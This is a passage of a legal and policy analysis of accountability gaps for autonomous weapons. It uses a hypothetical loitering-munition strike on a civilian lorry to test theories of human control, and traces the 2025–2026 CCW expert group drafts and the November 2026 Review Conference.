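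The tracing condition works best as a rule about when an army may launch a munition. Under that rule, the army may launch only if at least one person understands both the munition and the road. Breaking the rule does not make anyone a war criminal, but a state that had adopted it as binding could punish whoever ignored it.

### Sufficient information and shared work

Human control may demand too much of one person. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, propose three elements of control that several people can share. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, designers and testers ensure that people can control the weapon, and operators receive proper training.

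Horowitz and Scharre base their argument on how armed forces already fight. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may rely on the lawyers, planners and commanders who approved it. None of them needs to know everything about the attack, and each is responsible for their own part. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, had proposed requiring commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". Horowitz and Scharre object that people have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult.

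This describes military work more realistically, but it leaves the lorry case unsolved. If the pilot's target turns out to be a school, an investigator can ask the planners why they chose that building, but nobody chose the flour lorry. By Horowitz and Scharre's standard, the commander lacked sufficient information, because the manual left out a fact needed to judge the attack, and the commander had no way of noticing the omission. Each person can still answer for their own part, but in this case none of the parts is a war crime.

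*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) combines earlier proposals into a framework that helps to locate such failures. Its five main elements are awareness, weaponeering (choosing and configuring a weapon for a task), control of the context, predictability, and accountability. Awareness guides the choice of weapon and the control of its context. Awareness and control of the context allow people to predict what the weapon will do, and accountability depends on the other four elements.

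The failure in the lorry case begins with awareness. Because the commander did not know about the covers, they chose an unsuitable munition and hour, and predicted a risk of 3% instead of 45%. Kwik lists three ways awareness can fail: ignorance of the system, automation bias and ignorance of the situation. This was ignorance of the system, so the remedy is a better manual rather than more reconnaissance. The framework is useful to investigators and trainers, but if accountability depends on awareness, a commander who was unaware through no fault of their own is not accountable.

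### Accepting responsibility beforehand

Devitt (2023) suggests in *Meaningful Human Command* that commanders could use an "advance control directive" to accept responsibility before the weapon operates. Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide.

Commanders would first work with the system in simulations run at a speed people can follow, with programmers slowing down a fast defensive weapon and speeding up a slow patrol. A commander could watch a month of simulated half-hour searches in an afternoon and see what the munition does when a flour lorry appears. The resulting directive would describe the weapon, the conditions in which it works, the permitted missions, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour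 the commander has authorised, and require records for later review.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has weaknesses. There is much evidence from decades of experience that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely develops as the patient imagined. War is at least as unpredictable. But she argues that autonomous systems can operate within limits and cannot change their minds about what their commander authorised, so it may be possible to plan for some of their functions.

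A directive would have helped in the lorry case if the manufacturer had been obliged to declare in it every known weakness, because the commander would have read about the covers before signing. If the manufacturer had still declared only the average, the simulation would probably have left out the problem too. Devitt argues that a commander given only partial information, selected to serve somebody's agenda, cannot be morally responsible for the result. Without a duty to declare every known weakness, the signature would make the commander easy to blame, which is the danger Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

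Signing a directive also does not satisfy the mental element of a crime. A commander who writes "I accept responsibility for all strikes" has not thereby intended to kill a driver. Listing every conceivable risk would not be enough either. Malik and colleagues quote the ICTY's appeal judgment in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat commander in Bosnia, which held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". A directive could still support a disciplinary charge, and a specific warning in it would be strong evidence of recklessness.

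### Collective responsibility

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), the philosopher Seumas Miller argues for joint responsibility. In one of his examples, a soldier sees a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts confirm this from drone video, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each person pursues a shared end and relies on the others to do their part, so Miller concludes that each is morally responsible for the death, jointly with the others.

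The commander, the supervisor and their staff fit this description because they are all trying to stop the ammunition. The engineers fit it less well, because they finished their work before anyone had thought of this attack and wanted to build a munition that sells. Seumas Miller would still hold designers and manufacturers partly responsible if they knew the weapon's effects would be unpredictable.

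His most useful suggestion is that institutions can close gaps by redesigning people's roles. An army could require one officer to compare the full test report with local traffic before every launch. That officer would have a duty to learn both facts about the covers, and failing to do so would be a definite breach by an identifiable person. The task is limited to comparing known errors with known traffic. A broader role would have the same problem as Saxon's general, because no officer can check everything.

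Seumas Miller also sees a possible case for making a military unit criminally liable as a whole, with heavier punishment for those who contributed more. The unit might include people whose only fault was failing to prevent or report what others did. The ICC could not use this approach, because it tries only individuals. National courts could if their law allowed it, but the law would have to define the unit carefully, or it would punish people who had no chance of knowing what had gone wrong.

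### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Autonomous weapons increase the number of people involved. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people who work with drone swarms, traces the chain of decisions from the original concept through data, training, testing and use, and describes a responsibility gap in which no single link in this chain can rightly be blamed. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) similarly argues that it is hard to blame any one user, developer or other party for what an AI agent does, because none of them has complete control.

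The problem can arise even if everyone has the relevant information. Suppose ten people each make a decision that raises the risk of a wrongful attack by 40%. An initial risk of 1% then grows to 1% × 1.4¹⁰, or about 29%, though each person can truthfully say their decision made only a modest difference. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite".

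However, adding more people does not reduce what each of them knew. If all ten knew about the other nine decisions, each knowingly helped to create a 29% risk, and each can be fully responsible, as every member of a firing squad can. The objection is much stronger if each person reasonably believed that the others had left the risk at 1%. Shared control therefore makes responsibility hardest to assign when each person knows only part of what the others decided. Better communication would help both to share that knowledge and to assign responsibility.

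Attacks with ordinary weapons also involve many people, as at Kunduz, but investigators of that attack could work backwards from the crew's decision to fire at the building.

### Philosophers who deny that there is a gap

The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, whom Kozlovski cites, argue that this discussion rests on a mistake. They say harm caused by an autonomous machine may be blameless, in which case no blame is missing. Otherwise, the blame belongs to people such as the designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real danger is that people build machines whose risks are morally unacceptable.

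Seumas Miller reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. He argues that if the authorities knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable and deployed it anyway, they are morally responsible for the bad results. This resembles the earlier reply to Sparrow. It also answers Matthias, because knowing that a weapon is unpredictable is itself relevant knowledge.

In the lorry case, these philosophers are probably right about moral blame. The engineers should have put the warning in the manual, and the reviewer should have opened the annex. But Miller expressly leaves open whether there is a legal gap. Carelessness of this kind is not a war crime, so several people can be to blame for a strike even though no one can be convicted for it.

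*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that accountability is impossible in groups of humans and AI agents that meet certain formal conditions. The proof therefore does not show that every autonomous weapon creates an accountability gap.

Part of the dispute comes from using one word for several things. Kozlovski separates accountability, which means that someone can fairly be blamed or sanctioned, from answerability, which means being able to explain a decision. The commander in the lorry case can explain the choice of road, hour and time limit without deserving punishment. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* likewise lists a public accountability gap, in which citizens get no explanation from public institutions. The driver's family could face that gap even if everyone agreed that no one should go to prison.

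### Records of who decided what

Investigators need records from every stage to explain the strike or support a prosecution. Kuwali calls for logs of design, programming, testing, deployment and operational decisions. The table lists the likely holders of these records, but arrangements differ between countries.

| Record | What it helps to prove | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Software version, training data and test results | What the munition could recognise, and which errors its makers knew about | Manufacturer and defence ministry |
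| Legal review and its conditions | Which uses the state approved | Defence ministry |
| Target profile, threshold and limits for this launch | What the commander authorised | The unit that launched the munition |
| Traffic reports and warnings, with times of receipt | What the commander knew or could have known | Headquarters and intelligence services |
| Pictures, sensor readings and matching score | Why the munition selected this lorry | Control station, if the data arrived |
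| Alerts, approvals, refusals and link delays | What the supervisor saw, and when they acted | Control station |

The exact software version matters because the army may have updated the munition after its legal review. With the right version and the original sensor data, investigators could repeat the munition's decision, then remove the canvas cover from the picture and run the software again. If the score fell below the threshold, they would have good evidence that the cover caused the attack, though the same experiment with a later version might prove nothing.

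A loitering munition destroys its memory when it explodes, so it has to send its data before impact. If the enemy is jamming the link, the army may have no sensor record of the strike that most needs an explanation. It would still have the commander's settings and the last data it received.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, warn that inquiries may be unable to establish who authorised an attack, under which orders and on what data. Australian defence policy already requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI, and written records whenever officers delegate authority or transfer accountability. Blycha and colleagues propose to build on such rules by registering each system to a responsible legal person. Software would check the system's actions against its orders and record every verdict and approval under a named officer. It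 would also store a digest of the data, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered the data. They leave lethal autonomous weapons for another paper.

Such a log would make it much harder to change the record of events after a scandal. But a digest can only show that nobody has changed the data, which may have been wrong from the start. An officer whose approval was recorded may also have pressed the button without reading the warning beside it. Investigators would still have to question people and compare their accounts with the log.

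### Access to the records

Secrecy can prolong the division of knowledge that helped cause the strike. The manufacturer may treat its test results as a trade secret, and the army may classify the mission file. An investigator with only the mission file would see a cautious commander and a 3% risk, while the test results alone would show a weakness but not whether it ever mattered.

The secrecy can also harm the accused. If prosecutors said the commander knew about the covers, the commander would want to show that the warning appeared only in the ministry's annex, which the ministry might refuse to release. Defence ministries could avoid part of this problem with purchase contracts that require manufacturers to preserve the relevant software and give investigators access to it.

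International courts have limited power to obtain military records. In the Corfu Channel case, which arose after mines damaged two British warships off Albania in 1946, the International Court of Justice asked Britain for its naval orders. Britain refused, citing secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal. But the court accepted in the same judgment that a victim state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when another state has exclusive control of the territory where the harm occurred. Claimants could argue for similar freedom when the defendant state controls all the records of a strike.

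The ICC depends on states for evidence, and Article 72 of the Rome Statute lets them withhold information to protect national security. Judges may draw inferences about the facts from what is missing, but the prosecution still has to prove guilt. A missing log can therefore help a claim against the state much more than a charge against the commander.

Parliaments could examine secret records without publishing them, but many lack the power to do so. Malik and colleagues studied oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that at most one could lawfully receive a report on the authorisation of a particular autonomous cyber operation. The laws that give these bodies access to classified material often exclude current operations.

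Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify such a body within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber system that could affect civilian infrastructure. Its members could question the technical reviewers in private and would publish a finding with the secret parts removed. They argue that writing a false report is easy, but that several people would find it hard to keep up a false story under questioning. They say they know of no direct test of this idea.

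A similar rule for munitions might have revealed the error in time, if a member of parliament had asked the reviewer what was in the annex. After the strike, the driver's family would learn little from the 72-hour notice about why the munition selected that lorry, because the government would have written the notice when it authorised the weapon. To find out why, someone outside the army would need access to the test results, the mission file and the control station's log together.

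## What states have agreed about human control

Most of these ideas about records and access are still proposals, but in 2019 the parties to the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles drafted by the GGE. Under one, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another requires states to operate autonomous weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.

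Under the first principle, nobody can defend the attack on the flour lorry by saying that the munition chose the target. But the principle does not specify who is accountable or what that person must have done wrong. If the engineers, the commander and the supervisor all lacked the mental element of a crime, a court would convict none of them, and this would be consistent with the principle.

The principles are not a treaty either. In 2023 the parties asked the GGE to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

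### From the December 2025 draft to the September report

The GGE's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised his working draft. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version included a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, no longer contains the ban. It says that such judgement and control "is needed" for the weapons' use and effects to comply with international law, and that states "should" ensure it through a list of measures. The provisions on human control were therefore largely advisory before the final year of talks began.

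The table compares that draft with the report that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | By 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement and control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" | Still a requirement, now worded as "control and human judgement" |
| Legal and ethical assessment | A person assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | No duty to consider ethics |
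| Operating limits | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Apparently kept |
| Military objects | Use only against "military objects" | Gone by July |
| Mission parameters | The weapon cannot change them "significantly" without a person | "Material" replaces terms such as "substantially" |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or a similar mechanism | Apparently kept |
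| Training and testing | States ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limits | States ensure only that people can understand its use and effects |
| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Gone |
| Investigation | "Effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on incidents | A shorter provision |
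| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | In the July draft, gone by the end |

On 3 September, the Chair explained that he had deleted the paragraph on manufacture because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

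The change to the provision on training would matter a great deal in the lorry case. The Chair reasoned that nobody can guarantee that people understand something, so the new text requires only that they be able to understand it. Suppose again that the warning about canvas covers appears only in an annex to the test report. The state fell short under the December wording because the commander did not understand the munition's worst weakness, but under the new wording it can reply that anyone who opened the annex would have understood that weakness.

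The Chair preferred "material" because he found "substantially" ambiguous, but the new word is hardly clearer. If the munition lowered its own threshold from 0.90 to 0.80, the change would be important under any wording. If it moved its search area 200 metres north, the importance would depend on whether the new area contains a flour mill, and neither word helps to decide that.

He also cut the paragraph on investigation to its "essence" to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. This may be the most harmful change for the driver's family. An inquiry is the most likely way to bring the test report and the mission file together, and a state with no duty to have an effective procedure could close the case after questioning only the supervisor.

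The restriction to "military objects" had disappeared earlier. The ICRC understood it as a limit to military objectives by nature, and wants that limit restored. The phrase is looser than that, and an army could have argued that requisitioning a lorry makes it a military object.

### The last day of drafting

The words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" were added to the text after December. The July draft made these qualities requirements for how the weapons work, and the ICRC urged states to keep them. But on the final day American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the report and removed them, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays reporting by the Washington Post and criticism by Human Rights Watch. References to the design and development of the weapons were also removed.

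*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) reports that the two countries each brought about ten legal experts to a closed meeting, where smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the rewriting. The Post relied on documents and three anonymous sources. Neither government answered its questions.

The two delegations also removed a requirement that people review targets selected by AI before an attack. The nearest provision in the December draft is the human assessment of legal obligations, which a commander could carry out once, before launch. A duty to review every target would have prohibited the munition from attacking any lorry that a person had not seen, which is close to a ban on using it autonomously.

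The Chair acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not regard some of the deleted words as agreed terms of IHL with a shared meaning. That objection was reasonable, since a court might well struggle to decide how much explanation makes a weapon "explainable". Traceability is easier to apply, because an investigator either can or cannot reconstruct which picture and which software version led to the strike. A munition that destroys the only copy of its sensor data would not be traceable.

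Yu reports that, according to the Post, some of the deleted clauses resemble those in the Pentagon's own 2023 directive. This suggests that American officials objected less to the practices than to accepting them in an international text, although a revision of the directive was pending.

After these cuts, the report still requires human control and judgement, and restricts weapons that cannot operate within the law of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the report did not fully reflect three years of progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

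### "Control" and "judgement"

A year before the adoption, Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, listed how to ensure human control as one of the main disagreements in the GGE. The ICRC and campaigners want "meaningful human control", while American policy refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment". The December phrase combined "control" and "judgment", but "context-appropriate" did not specify how much of either was needed, much as "appropriate" does not in the American policy.

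Judgement and control would require different things of the commander on the road. The commander exercises judgement by weighing the traffic, the error rate and the value of the ammunition before launch, which requires no power over the munition afterwards. Control is the ability to determine or limit what the munition does, through a deadline, a boundary or an order to abort, and a person can have it without thinking about how to use it.

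A rule that required only judgement or only control would permit a serious failure. If only judgement were required, a commander could think carefully before launching a munition but have no way to recall it when families fled onto the road. A supervisor who approved every target match without looking would comply with a rule that required only control.

Control is also easier to prove than judgement. Investigators can check the mission file for a deadline and the control station's log for whether an order to abort could have reached the munition. Evidence of judgement comes mainly from the commander's own account and any reasons they recorded at the time. A state that expects to be sued therefore has some reason to prefer "judgement". Its officials could fairly answer that an army can satisfy a rule about control by installing a button, even if the person beside it contributes nothing to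 the decision.

The order of the words may also matter. Presenting the adopted report a week later, the Chair referred to "control and human judgment", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey had used the same words on the day of adoption. Read strictly, the phrase requires only the judgement to be human, so a state might argue that software can exercise the control, for example by keeping the munition inside its boundary. That argument would be weak if the adopted report kept the human chain of command that Armenia had welcomed in the 3 September draft.

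States also disagree about whether the requirement is new. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that reports on the talks, says the Chair moved the requirement from the part of the draft on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This suggests that states would be taking on an additional obligation.

### Turkey's understanding and the other positions

Turkey rejected that reading a few hours before the adoption. According to the UN transcript, its delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate added that the paragraph on mission parameters allows a weapon to act autonomously, including to navigate and protect itself, within parameters a person has authorised.

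Turkey is probably right that the text does not require constant control. Limiting how many attacks a weapon may make "autonomously", as the December draft did, implies that nobody directly controls each one. A commander who launched the munition for half an hour without a radio link could therefore comply if the other limits were tight enough. Turkey's claim that the text sets no new standard is more doubtful, because existing IHL does not expressly prohibit a weapon from changing its own mission parameters. But other states may find it hard to hold Turkey to a standard it declined in advance.

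At the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference in September, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with international humanitarian law but said that each state should decide its forms and methods. A state would find it almost impossible to breach such a requirement, since it could describe whatever its commanders did as the form of control it had chosen. Russia also argued that existing law fully applies, that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

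The United States shares the view that existing law is enough. Reuters reported in March, in an article carried by ThePrint, that both countries opposed new binding rules. The Chair told Reuters that others want such rules to close supposed accountability gaps.

China's position was less definite. At the preparatory meeting, it welcomed the report, supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW and asked for the next mandate to be one that everyone could accept. It did not say there whether the rules should be binding or how much control a person should have.

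Austria wanted to start negotiating. It complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and argued that another mandate only to discuss the issues would not resolve those the experts had left open. The ICRC had asked states to begin negotiations in 2027.

In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, told the GGE that "meaningful responsibility and accountability" are possible only with meaningful human control. For the same reason, it welcomed the December provisions on training and clear controls, which help users to understand a weapon. The claim that responsibility requires such control is slightly too strong, because a state can be responsible for launching a weapon over which it kept no control. It is more convincing for individuals, because a criminal court would have to examine their control and knowledge.

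In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots also asked the GGE to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations", which precedes the measures on testing, training and bias. The phrase makes these measures look like good practice that goes beyond what the law requires.

Support for negotiations grew during these arguments. In September 2025 a group of 42 states said it was ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, including 66 parties to the CCW.

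### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed mandate then shrank. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, all of the proposal's operative parts were in square brackets, which mark text that states still dispute.

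On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol", then a protocol, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

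The parties therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the GGE's mandate covers 2027 and 2028. The experts will draft provisions and recommend whether to adopt them as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. States will decide between the two only after the drafting.

Most governments wanted a stronger mandate. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, campaigned together for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the CCW decides by consensus among its 128 parties. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. Agreeing on even the weaker mandate took an all-night session that ended just before 5 a.m., according to a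 Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". That description is partly justified, because the new mandate covers the instrument itself, while the old one covered only its elements. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its disappointment is understandable, since either Russia or the United States can still refuse a binding text in 2028.

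Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. The treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions both came from such negotiations. A treaty made that way could keep the provisions dropped in the GGE, including traceability. But it would bind only the states that joined, so it would not help the driver's family if the state that launched the munition stayed out.

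### What the text would add in court

The September report is not a treaty, as France reminded the GGE, so proving that a state ignored it would not be enough to win a case.

Lawyers could still use it as evidence. Suppose the driver's family claims the state failed to take feasible precautions by launching a munition that nobody could recall. If the state replies that deactivation was an unusual demand, the family's lawyers can show that the GGE discussed it for years as an ordinary means of control. The state would then have to explain why deactivation was not feasible on that road.

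A claimant might go further and argue that human control is now required by customary law, which forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Turkey anticipated this argument. It called the text a "technical reference", denied that accepting the wording meant recognising settled custom, and said that each "must" applies to a state only as far as its existing obligations go. Since Russia and the United States also resist new rules, a court would probably reject the claim.

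The provisions would matter more if the new mandate led to a binding protocol. The next table uses the December draft as a model for such a protocol, with all its measures made duties.

| Provision | Existing law | What could prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on civilians | The same rule | The same evidence as now |
| Legal review of new weapons | Already binding on parties to Additional Protocol I | No review on file |
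| Review of important modifications | States disagree about which changes count | A lower threshold without a new review |
| Operating limits | Only indirectly, through the rules of attack | A mission file with no time limit or boundary |
| Deactivation | Only indirectly, through the duty to cancel unlawful attacks | A munition with neither a recall signal nor a self-destruct mechanism |
| Human approval of changes to mission parameters | No specific rule | A log showing that the munition widened its own target profile |
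| Investigation of incidents | States must pursue suspected grave breaches, the most serious war crimes | No inquiry into the driver's death |

The first provision would change nothing, and the second would matter mainly for states outside the Protocol, such as the United States. The others could help, because an investigator can use documents or a design to check whether a state complied, without establishing what anyone intended. The provision on parameters is especially useful because the state would be in breach if the munition could widen its own profile, even if no officer knew this had happened.

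But the draft tends to word existing duties more firmly than new ones. Under it, states "must" suppress violations of IHL, which they already have to do, but "should" set operating limits and make deactivation possible. The duty to investigate was the main exception, and the Chair shortened it. The September report seems to follow the same pattern. Turkey's list of paragraphs containing "must" includes the one on legal review but not the one on measures of control, though Turkey said its list was incomplete.

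The December draft calls for limits on duration but sets no maximum, and firmer verbs would not supply one. The eight-hour search would therefore comply, although it carried a 38% chance of at least one wrongful attack. The family would have to rely on another part of the same provision, under which users must be able to "adequately" anticipate and control the effects. A court would then face the same argument about acceptable risk as under present law. A rule that the search must end when the commander's information expires would be easier to enforce.

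The draft's provision on deactivation has a similar weakness. It joins its options with "and/or", so an army could comply by fitting a self-destruct timer without any means of recall. The timer would not protect a driver who enters the area ten minutes after launch.

All these duties would also bind states, so a breach would lead to state responsibility, not to a person's conviction. The December draft requires states to ensure "individual accountability", but only in line with their obligations under IHL. This requirement would not make the commander's conduct a crime if it was not one already.

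A protocol could go further by requiring states to punish certain conduct. The CCW's amended protocol on mines, adopted in 1996, already does this for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules. Similar wording for autonomous weapons would cover a commander who sent the munition to a road that only civilians used. In the case of the canvas covers, "wilfully" would reopen the dispute about recklessness, and the commander, who believed that the risk was 3%, would probably still be acquitted. To cover that case, states would have to make a careless omission, such as leaving a known weakness out of the manual, an offence in itself.
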